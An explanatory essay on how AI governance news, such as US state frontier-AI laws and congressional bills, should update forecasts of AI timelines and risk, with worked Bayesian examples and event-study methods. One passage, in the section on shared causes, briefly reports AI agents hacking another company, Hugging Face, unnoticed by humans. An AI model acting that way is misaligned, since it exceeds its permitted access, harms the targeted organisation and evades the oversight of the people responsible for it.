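# How news about AI governance should update forecasts of AI progress and risk

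## Which news, which forecasts, and how one could affect the other

AI governance consists of the laws, official institutions, international agreements and company rules that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. Forecasters assign probabilities to what AI will be able to do, when, and what harm it will cause. Each time a government or company announces something, they have to decide whether to change their estimates. Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Definitions of AGI differ enough to shift a forecast of when it will arrive by decades.

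The United States alone produced a lot of AI governance news in 2026. Three states now have laws for the largest AI developers, while Congress has many proposals but no statute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote in November's congressional elections. Democrats won both chambers, but a Republican holds the White House, so the law firm considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain.

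### Kinds of governance news

Announcements differ mostly in how much changes on the day they appear. A binding law changes the most, at least on paper. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July. The law covers models that earn more than $500 million a year and took massive computing power to train, and it mirrors laws that California and New York adopted in late 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, meaning a developer's published plan for handling severe risks. A law that requires disclosure is very different news from one that can stop a company from training a model, though headlines call both regulation.

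Scheduled enforcement is the date on which the duties in an existing law begin. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, the maximum penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. People have long known the date, so its arrival brings little surprise, meaning news they did not already expect. Some details remain uncertain. For instance, a state spokesperson would not say how New York will pursue a company that fails to register.

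Forecasting the effect of a voluntary pledge also requires estimating the chance that the signatories will keep it once doing so becomes expensive. Tam, in *United States*, counts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the current administration prefers. International agreements have the same difficulty, since each government has to carry out its part and the others have to be able to check that it has.

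A company policy or pause is a developer's decision about its own conduct, such as rewriting its safety framework, holding back a model or halting a training run. Because no legislature has to vote, the company can put the decision into effect the same day and reverse it just as easily.

Everything else, which is most of the news, is a statement of intent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged slower AI development, and President Trump's dismissal of such calls two days later. California's recommendations for AI safety legislation, which Varona (2026) reported on 18 November in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, are also statements of intent, as are bills that have not been enacted.

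The FRONTIER Act shows how long that can take. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June and then split it up. They introduced the part dealing with the most powerful systems as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). All of these steps were news, but none changed what a developer may do.

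### The estimates, and how people produce them

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined capability, and people usually quote its median. A risk forecast is the probability that AI causes a defined harm by a stated date. A policy forecast is the probability of an event such as Congress passing a law, and it shows how much people already expected an announcement. Share and bond prices reflect expectations about profits and economic growth, so they are only indirect evidence of what investors expect from AI.

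AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects several of these from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Its June 2026 edition listed a 49% chance of AGI before 2030, a 21% chance of a rogue AI emerging before 2031, and a 16% chance of a US AI safety law or order by December.

Most Metaculus forecasters are unpaid. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability. Nobody stakes money, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* names accuracy leaderboards, tournament prizes and the desire to be right as the motives. The site combines the entries into a Community Prediction, which Metaculus describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Users may revise their forecasts at any time until a question closes, so the figure can in principle react within hours. It has some inertia, though, because an old forecast stays in the pool, with shrinking weight, until its owner changes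 or withdraws it, and the median may not move when people revise their forecasts without crossing it. For example, if five equally weighted forecasts are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and a new law persuades the top two forecasters to come down to 42 and 45%, the median is still 40%.

Polymarket and Kalshi are markets where people trade contracts for real money. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Manifold works similarly but uses play money. Markets react quickly because a trader who thinks a price is wrong can act at once, without waiting for a crowd to change its mind. They are much worse at forecasting the distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bet on a question decades away ties up the bettor's capital until the end, and that wealthy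 traders can move the price of a thinly traded contract. A market may therefore be better suited to forecasting whether a bill passes by March than when AGI arrives.

Expert panels' forecasts are measured only at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute surveys them every month, but on changing subjects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time it repeated a question from its opening wave, which asked how much AI will affect society by 2040 on a scale that goes up to 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. That 0.20 rise combines any effects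 of the laws, pledges and model releases from those nine months, and two readings are not enough to separate them.

News can also come out during a survey wave. This wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On 8 May, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published a result already within the range that the median panelists expected for the end of the year. Panelists who answered in April could not have known about that result.

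Other researchers forecast by extrapolating trends in computing power or test scores. Governance news affects these forecasts only when the researcher decides that it changes an input to the model.

Share and bond prices can move within minutes, but for many reasons at once. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned on 12 November. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese developers' access to restricted chips. Nobody can tell from the price alone how much of the fall, if any, the rule caused. Researchers use event studies to try to separate such effects, comparing price movements around an event with those at other times.

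Forecasts from these instruments differ by far more than a typical announcement is likely to move any of them. LEAP's median expert gave 2050 for AGI, on the condition that it arrives before 2100, with a 25% chance by 2039, compared with the 49% chance before 2030 on AI Digest's list. The forecasters differ, and so does the target. LEAP asked about a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Crowd platforms need a narrower target that somebody can verify, which Sarma and colleagues think probably makes the platforms' dates earlier. Measuring the effect of news therefore requires following a single question on one platform, with its wording unchanged.

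### From a licensing law to a forecast

Suppose a country passes a law requiring a licence to train any model above a certain amount of computing power. Some American proposals come fairly near this. Senate negotiators want the government to have the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Officials could use such a power so rarely that it would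 hardly slow anyone down, whereas a licence requirement would affect every large training run.

The most obvious effect of the licensing law is to delay training runs. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows roughly fourfold to sixfold a year. At fourfold growth, if licensing delays every run by six months, the largest run at any given date uses half the computing power it otherwise would. That is a reason to move timelines later by up to about six months, or less if developers spend the wait improving their algorithms.

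The law may also make AI safer at a given level of capability, because a licence can require testing and security measures. That would lower a risk forecast without necessarily changing the timeline.

Developers can also avoid a rule by training in another country or just under the threshold. Chinese developers did something similar when they rented restricted chips in overseas data centers, a loophole that the rule of 16 November addressed. Such moves undo part of the delay, and they raise the risk if the new location has weaker oversight.

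Less obviously, the law may be evidence that AI is further along than people thought, which should move the timeline *earlier*. Legislators rarely pass such a drastic measure without a reason. Officials may have seen test results that the public has not, or companies may have dropped their opposition because of what their unreleased models can do. How much earlier the timeline should move depends on how likely the same people were to support the law without any private knowledge. Trump, answering the calls for a slowdown, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could ruin them. AI company leaders may be alarmed by their own systems, or they may be acting out of commercial interest. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would override some state AI laws. The more commercial interest explains their support, the weaker that support is as evidence about the technology.

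Finally, a law can signal later policy. Illinois followed California and New York, so a first licensing law might well raise the chance of a second. But a national law could, depending on the version, leave developers with lighter duties than the states would have imposed by then. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal legislation would take over the frontier safety laws of all three states, while Trahan's later rewrite would override only the less stringent ones.

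| Route | Timeline forecast | Risk once the capability exists |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Later | Same, or lower if safety research uses the time |
| Safer development | Little change | Lower |
| Displacement | Part of the delay disappears | Higher where oversight is weaker |
| Private knowledge revealed | Earlier, if it concerns fast progress | Depends on what people knew |
| Signal of later policy | Later if stricter rules follow | Lower if those rules work |

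Some invented numbers show how risk can fall when the timeline shortens and rise when it lengthens. If we ignore harm from weaker systems, the risk by 2035 is the probability that a dangerous capability arrives by 2035 times the probability that it then causes a catastrophe by that date. If those probabilities start at 50% and 10%, the risk is 5%. If the law is mainly evidence of fast progress but its safety conditions work, they might become 60% and 7%, which shortens the timeline but lowers the risk to 4.2%. If the law instead delays AI but pushes the work to places where developers are less careful, they might become 45% and 12%, which lengthens the timeline but raises the risk to 5.4%.

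Delay alone, with probabilities of 45% and 10%, lowers the risk to 4.5% without making AI any safer. Some of the harm may just happen in 2036, after the forecast's cut-off.

### When the policy and the forecast share a cause

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN reports that members of both parties proposed bills, particularly after that attack, and the sponsors of one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, cited it as an example of what AI systems can do without humans noticing. If a forecaster raised her risk estimate in the same weeks, the attack could have caused both the bills and her update, even if the bills didn't influence her at all.

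This is the problem of reverse causation. Strictly, the term means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause, as when forecasts provoke regulation, a possibility Sarma and colleagues note. The term is also used loosely to include a shared cause, such as a jump in capability, which is the bigger problem for AI. If legislators tend to act just after AI has done something alarming, policy news will keep coinciding with shorter timelines, and a careless reader of the chart will conclude that regulation speeds up AI. Events also seldom follow that order neatly. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't fully explain the FRONTIER Act.

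Asking forecasters in advance doesn't remove the difficulty. Metaculus offers conditional pairs, in which people forecast one event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Suppose they give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if a licensing law passes and 50% if it fails. They may well still believe that the law would slow AI down, because a world in which it passes is probably one in which AI has already advanced a long way. The ten-point difference reflects that progress as well as any effect of the law.

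### How far forecasts move, and how far they should

We can measure whether forecasts move after governance news, but judging whether they should move requires an account of what the news implies as evidence, for which there is a formula. A chart can mislead someone who confuses the two questions. For example, a timeline forecast might stay flat on the day a licensing law passes. Forecasters may have expected the law for months and already accounted for it. They may think it is too weak to matter, or that the delay it causes and the progress it reveals roughly cancel out. Or they may not have looked at the question since spring. The line would look the same in all four cases, but only in the last would the forecasters have made a mistake.

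## How large an update a piece of news warrants

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

> odds after the news = odds before the news × Bayes factor

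The Bayes factor is how likely the news was if the claim is true, divided by how likely it was if the claim is false. News that was equally likely either way has a factor of 1 and should not change the forecast, however dramatic it sounds.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI companies have unreleased models far ahead of anything public. The companies then announce support for a licensing law. She thinks there was a 60% chance of that if they have such models and a 30% chance if they don't, so the news doubles her odds from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. But the law might also hurt the companies' smaller rivals. If she therefore decides they had a 50% chance of supporting it even without the models, the news multiplies her original odds by 1.2 instead, and her probability rises only to 23%.

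Factors from several pieces of news multiply only if each piece adds something new. If a second company endorses the law because the first one did, its endorsement has a factor close to 1. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

### From a bill's chances to a risk forecast

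Most governance news changes the probability that some policy will take effect. To see what that does to a risk forecast, start with the forecast as a weighted average of two conditional forecasts:

> risk = P(policy) × P(harm given policy) + [1 − P(policy)] × P(harm given no policy)

Now suppose the news changes P(policy) and leaves both conditional forecasts alone. Subtracting the old risk from the new one gives a working formula:

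> change in risk = change in P(policy) × [P(harm given policy) − P(harm given no policy)]

The size of the update depends on how surprising the news is and on how much riskier or safer the forecaster thinks the world is with the policy than without it.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of harm at 4% with a law and 5% without it. If she thought the law had a 30% chance of passing, her overall risk estimate was 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.7%, and enactment lowers it to 4.0%. If she thought it had a 90% chance, her estimate was already 4.1%, and enactment lowers it by only 0.1 points. An announcement that raises the chance of passage from 30% to 40%, such as a committee chair's endorsement, also lowers her estimate by 0.1 points. So a minor step for a bill that seemed unlikely to pass can warrant as large an update as the enactment of a bill that everybody expected to pass.

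The failure of an expected law warrants a larger update than its passage. If the bill with a 90% chance of passing fails, her risk estimate rises from 4.1% to 5.0%. No news about the bill's chances can move her estimate by more than one point, because her two conditional forecasts are only one point apart. A commentator who cuts his estimate from 5% to 2% when the law passes must think the law matters at least three times as much as she thinks it does, or have learned something else from its passage.

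Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate how much an event matters. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) does this for the 2004 US presidential election. On election afternoon, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 percentage points on a prediction market, while futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.7%. Dividing the fall in futures by the fall in Bush's chance implies that shares were worth 2.3% more under Bush than under his opponent, John Kerry. That night, as the votes came in, Bush's chance rose by 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%, which implies a similar difference of 2.0%.

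Dividing a price change by the change in an event's probability gives very unreliable estimates when a researcher has to guess the starting probability. Someone who assumes that Bush started with a 50% chance of winning divides the price change by 0.5, while someone who assumes 90% divides it by 0.1 and gets an effect five times as large. Snowberg and colleagues tried nine plausible event windows. With a starting probability of 50%, the estimates ranged from −1.5% to 2.6%. When they let the starting probability vary between 30% and 90%, the estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%.

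Changes in risk forecasts also depend on how expected the news was. If a crowd gave a law a 90% chance of passing and lowers its risk estimate by 0.1 points when the law passes, it thinks the law reduces risk by one point. If it gave the law a 30% chance, the same drop means it thinks the law reduces risk by only about a seventh of a point. Anyone interpreting the drop therefore needs a forecast of the law's passage from just before it passed.

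News about a policy is often partly about what the policy contains, but the working formula assumes it is only about whether the policy happens. Suppose the forecaster's 4% was an average over several versions of the bill, and legislators pass a weak one under which she puts the chance of harm at 4.8%. If she had given passage a 30% chance, her estimate rises from 4.7% to 4.8%, even though she thinks the weak law is better than nothing, because her earlier estimate included the chance of a better law.

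### Why a law that helps can raise the forecast

The formula calls for conditional forecasts, which, like the answers to Metaculus' conditional pairs, reflect both a law's effects and what people can learn about AI from its passage. Using an estimate of the law's effects alone could produce an update in the wrong direction.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is highly dangerous and a 70% chance that it is much less so, and the public doesn't know which is true. A law would lower the chance of harm from 12% to 10% if the danger is high, and from 2% to 1.5% if it is low. Legislators have some private information about the danger, so the law has an 80% chance of passing if the danger is high and a 20% chance if it is low.

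| World | Law | Probability | Chance of harm | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | Passes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 10% | 2.40 points |
| High danger | Fails | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 12% | 0.72 points |
| Low danger | Passes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1.5% | 0.21 points |
| Low danger | Fails | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 2% | 1.12 points |

Before the vote, the risk is the sum of the last column, 4.45%. The law has a 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 chance of passing. If it passes, only the first and third rows are still possible, and the probability of high danger rises from 30% to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. (Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result, since 3 to 7 times a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 is 12 to 7.) The risk is then (2.40 + 0.21) / 0.38, or about 6.9%. News that the law passed therefore raises the forecast by 2.4 points, even though the law lowers harm in every possible world.

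If the law fails, the same calculation with the other two rows gives (0.72 + 1.12) / 0.62, or about 3.0%. Putting the two conditional forecasts into the working formula gives 0.62 × (6.87% − 2.97%), which is the same 2.4-point rise as before, so the formula works if its inputs are correct.

To find the causal effect, we compare the same mix of worlds with and without the law. Imposing it everywhere gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1.5% = 4.05%. Imposing it nowhere gives 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5.0%, so the law lowers the risk by 0.95 percentage points on average. These are almost the same 4% and 5% as in the simpler example above, but there we could treat them as conditional forecasts because the law's passage was not evidence about the danger. A forecaster who treated them that way here would lower her estimate by 0.6 points on the day of enactment, when she should raise it by 2.4.

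The grim new forecast is not an argument against the law. With the probability of high danger now at 63%, repealing the law would raise the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, to 8.3%.

Legislators need only a little private information for a law's passage to raise the forecast rather than lower it. If the chance of passage in the low-danger world stays at 0.2, enactment leaves the forecast unchanged when the chance in the high-danger world is about 0.29, and should raise it when that chance is any higher. But if the public already knows everything legislators know, the legislators' vote is no evidence about the danger, and the forecast should change only because of the law's own effect. Two forecasters may react to the same law in opposite ways because only one of them thinks officials know something that forecasters don't.

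Prediction markets have the same problem. Wolfers and Zitzewitz noted in an early review that people using conditional markets still have to separate correlation from causation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power in North Korea affects both whether Hillary Clinton wins the US presidency and whether the country suffers a nuclear attack. Traders put the chance of an attack at one in three if Clinton wins, although electing her does nothing to cause one.

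The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, puts the distinction in the notation of causal inference. P(A|B) is the probability of A if you observe B, while P(A|do(B)) is the probability of A if somebody makes B happen. Suppose people bet on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price will reflect the danger of American and Russian forces fighting, but also the fact that a president who gives such an order is probably inclined to take other risks. Setting the dates so that the policy comes well before the outcome ensures that the outcome can't cause the policy, but the price will still include what the decision reveals about the person who made it.

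Dynomight wants the causal number because the essay is about using markets to make decisions. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted that idea, replied that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional, but he took no position on which kind. For governance news, a legislator deciding how to vote on a law needs its causal effect, while a forecaster who has just read that the law passed needs the ordinary conditional probability, because she is updating on an observation.

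More detailed questions can bring forecasters' answers closer to the causal effect. In the example, asking about the risk *in the high-danger world* would produce 10% with the law and 12% without it, which is the right order. A real questionnaire could specify a level of AI capability instead, but that helps only to the extent that the level captures what legislators are responding to.

### Forecasts should not drift in a known direction

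Before the companies announced anything, the forecaster who gave a 20% chance that they had far better unreleased models could have worked out how each possible announcement would change her estimate. By her first set of figures, the companies had a 36% chance of supporting the law, which would raise her estimate to 33%, and a 64% chance of not supporting it, which would lower it to 12.5%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the chance of each announcement, is 20%, the estimate she already had.

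A rational forecaster expects tomorrow's evidence to leave her probability estimate unchanged on average. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she would have reason to raise it today. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the idea to AI risk in an essay written after the release of GPT-4, when many people who hadn't been worried about AI suddenly were. The change was reasonable for anyone surprised by the rapid progress, but he thought that many people, himself included, had expected AI to improve quickly and still reacted as though it were news. Suppose you think there's an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you would put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If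 you say 10% now because the system still feels abstract, you are planning to change your mind when something you already expect happens.

Carlsmith noticed that he had made a version of this mistake. In 2021 he put the risk by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the AI is built. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

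The chance that a probability will ever multiply by *x* is also limited, to at most 1/*x*. A probability has at most a 50% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of growing tenfold, because otherwise those outcomes alone would pull the average of its possible future values above today's figure. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5%, says she would go to 10% if governments ever ordered an emergency halt to AI training, and thinks such a halt is 60% likely. The scenarios with a halt alone contribute 0.6 × 10% = 6%, which is more than her 5% total, so at least one of her three numbers is wrong.

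A forecaster can often guess which way her estimate will move next, though people sometimes take the principle to rule this out. When a helpful law has a 90% chance of passing, her risk estimate will probably fall from 4.1% to 4.0%, with a small chance of a jump to 5.0%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two moves cancel out. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. You probably won't see one, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. You can predict that rise now, but you'd be right not to raise your estimate in advance. AI risk could work similarly for somebody who thinks that AGI is likely but probably survivable.

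A risk forecast with a fixed deadline can fall steadily for years, because as time passes without the event, less time is left for it to happen. So a long run of movements in one direction on one question doesn't prove that forecasters are irrational. It's more suspicious if forecasts on many unrelated questions keep moving in predictable directions and the occasional large reversals don't offset those movements.

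The no-drift property applies to probabilities, not to the median dates that people usually quote for timelines. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060. Her median is 2030. If she is about to learn the truth, her expected new median is 0.6 × 2030 + 0.4 × 2060 = 2042, which is twelve years later than her current one, even though she isn't being irrational. A forecaster can apply the no-drift property or the working formula to timelines by using the probability that AGI arrives by a particular year.

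All of this assumes that the forecaster trusts her future judgement. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a fear of flying who know they'll think a crash is likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. A forecaster who knows she panics at headlines about emergency legislation is in a similar position. Carlsmith also warns against sticking to a low estimate just because a large revision would look inconsistent. If the old number was wrong, he recommends saying "oops" and moving to a better one.

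### Testing a series of forecasts

We can check an update directly only if we know what the news meant, and people disagree about that. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, avoid this problem by starting from the idea that somebody who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" measures movement by squaring each change in a probability *p* and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement between any two dates equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

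For example, the forecaster at 20% has a 36% chance of moving up by 13.3 points and a 64% chance of moving down by 7.5 points, so her expected movement is 0.36 × 0.133² + 0.64 × 0.075² = 0.010. Her uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It will be 0.222 if she goes to 33% and 0.109 if she goes to 12.5%, for an average of 0.15, so the expected reduction in uncertainty is also 0.010. Support from the companies would make her less certain here, but news can't make her less certain on average.

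For a single step from *p* to *p′*, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p′*). Without predictable drift, the expected value of *p′* is *p*, so this expression averages zero, and movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. If movement is consistently larger, the forecasts tend to move back towards 50%, as they would if a forecaster overreacted to each headline or forgot what she already knew. If it's consistently smaller, she may be underreacting.

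Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or about 1% excluding very small trades.

The equality holds between any two dates, so researchers can use the test on AI forecasts without waiting until 2050 to find out whether AGI arrived. They could take many long-range questions, compare the uncertainty in January with that in December, and see whether the forecasts moved too much in between.

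She would need a lot of data, though. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement across the whole dataset is at least 3. A revision of two percentage points contributes 0.02², or 0.0004, so reaching 3 takes 7,500 such revisions. If all of LEAP's roughly 390 panelists revised their forecasts on one question by two points in every survey, that would take 20 surveys. Even then, their revisions would be far from independent, because they would all be reacting to the same news about the same question. She would learn more from revisions on many different questions than from many people's revisions on one.

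Small revisions also make the test vulnerable to noise. Random error in people's answers adds to movement without reducing uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin show that it adds twice the variance of the error at each step. Modest errors hardly mattered in their simulations, where beliefs moved a lot. But a random error of two points, which seems quite possible for someone answering a survey about 2040, adds 0.0008 per revision, twice the movement from a genuine two-point change.

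A single series can fail the test only by moving too much. For a forecast that starts at 50%, total movement above 5 would reject rational updating with 95% confidence, and a tighter proof lowers that threshold to about 2.1. Even reaching 2.1 would take more than 50 swings of 20 points each. A single series can't be rejected for moving too little, because some rational forecasters receive very little information. Someone who ignores governance news also passes, because her forecasts look the same as those of a person who never saw it. The previous section's flat line after a licensing law would therefore pass, whichever of its four explanations is true.

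The test also reveals little about whether the forecasts are good. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, it flagged only 5 or 6% of people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, about the same rate at which it wrongly flagged perfect forecasters. Someone who puts AI risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both pass the test for decades.

A forecaster can get the direction of every governance update wrong and still have her movement match her reduction in uncertainty. In the earlier example, a law passes mostly in dangerous worlds, and the forecaster mistakes its causal effect for a conditional forecast. She starts at 4.6%, drops to 4.05% if the law passes and rises to 5.0% if it fails. With a 38% chance of passage, those moves average out to about zero, and her movement matches her reduction in uncertainty. Only the outcomes of enough similar questions could show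 that she should have moved the other way.

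## How an event study is designed and when it can be trusted

The tests in the previous section can show that people revise their forecasts too much, but not which news they were reacting to. Researchers use event studies to find that out. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to a 1933 study of 95 stock splits, in which the share price rose 57 times and fell 26 times. We can't learn much from that tally, because prices might have risen about as often without a split. Since then, economists have mostly added ways to estimate what would have happened without the event.

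### Choosing and dating the events

Researchers should fix a rule for choosing events before they look at any prices or forecasts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies US bond yields around AI model releases. Andrews and Farboodi picked the four companies most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard and counted every major update to those companies' flagship models. Anyone can apply the same rule to check their list of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

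Even a clear rule for choosing events can determine the result. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) took the list from an earlier version of their study and added models that anyone can download and modify. The average movement in yields then shrank to roughly zero.

A usable rule for choosing which governance news to study might be "every AI safety law that a US governor signs". "The most important AI policy announcements" wouldn't work, because people are more likely to remember an announcement as important if markets moved afterwards.

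The researcher then needs the date the public first learned about each event. With a newspaper story, it may be unclear whether traders heard the news before the previous day's close, so MacKinlay recommends counting both days. Legislation is harder to date. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors released a public draft seven weeks before they introduced the bill, so a study that used the date of introduction would miss whatever people had learned from the draft.

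### Choosing the outcome and the window

The researcher should name the outcome in advance, as one series or a short list of them. The event window is the set of days over which the researcher measures changes in that outcome. Andrews and Farboodi's main window runs from 30 trading days before each model release to 30 trading days after it. It starts before the release because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

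A long window captures leaks and slow reactions but also includes more unrelated news. If daily movements are independent, random variation grows with the square root of the window's length, so a 61-day window has almost eight times as much as a single day. MacKinlay calculates that a study of 50 shares with a true effect of 1% has a 94% chance of detecting the effect with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data. A monthly survey is therefore probably a poor way to measure the effect of governance news.

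### Estimating the abnormal movement

For shares, the usual model of normal movement is a straight line that relates a share's return to the market's:

> abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rₘ is the return on a broad index. The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier period, such as the 250 trading days before the event window, so that the event can't affect them. If a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and the market falls by 2%, we expect the share to fall by 3%. If the share actually falls by 4%, its abnormal return is −1%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window.

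MacKinlay demonstrated the method on 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies. He called an announcement good news if earnings were more than 2.5% above analysts' average forecast, and bad news if more than 2.5% below it. On the day of the announcement, good news produced an average abnormal return of 0.97% and bad news −0.68%, both many times their standard errors of about 0.1%. When earnings were within 2.5% of the forecast, the average was −0.09%.

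If he hadn't sorted the announcements by surprise, the average over all 600 would have been about 0.01%, and investors would have seemed not to care about earnings. A study of AI laws could be misleading in the same way if it pooled laws that were stricter than people expected with laws that were weaker.

His figures also show how much investors anticipate. Shares of companies with good news gained 2.4% over the 41-day window, and 1.0 percentage points of that gain came before the announcement.

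When events are close together, one day can belong to several windows. Björkegren, and Andrews and Farboodi after him, handle this with a regression on event-day indicators, which are variables equal to 1 on a particular day relative to an event and 0 otherwise. Björkegren's version is:

> Δyₜ = μ + Σᵢ Σₛ αₛ × 1{t = tᵢ + s} + εₜ

The left side is the change in the outcome on day t. The date of event i is tᵢ, and αₛ is the average effect s days after an event, or before it if s is negative. The constant μ is the ordinary trend, and ε is everything else. If a day comes one day after one release and two days before another, the regression models its change as μ + α₁ + α₋₂ + ε. The cumulative effect up to a given day is the sum of the α's from the start of the window through that day.

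Correcting for overlapping events works only if their effects add together and every event has roughly the same pattern of effects. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that otherwise the estimates mix effects from different days, but they think an imperfect correction is better than ignoring the overlap. The assumption of a shared pattern is harder to defend for governance news, since a new law and the repeal of one would presumably push forecasts in opposite directions.

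### Comparing the result with placebo dates

Prices and forecasts also move when nothing relevant happens, so the researcher has to find out how large an estimate chance alone would produce. In a permutation test, she picks random dates, recalculates the estimate as if the events had happened then, and repeats this thousands of times. Andrews and Farboodi draw 5,000 sets of these placebo dates. Each set has the same number of dates per calendar year as the real list, because releases became more frequent. If 1% of the sets produce a fall larger than the real one, the two-sided *p*-value is about 2%, which means that a result this extreme, in either direction, would turn up about 2% of the time if the events had no effect.

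Random dates don't preserve the pattern of real ones. A company may rush out a model because a competitor has just released one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore run a second test that keeps the event dates fixed and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test assumes that yields fluctuate similarly throughout the period, and it needs 199 trading days of data after the last event included. For events from September 2026, researchers couldn't run it with shifts that long until the summer of 2027.

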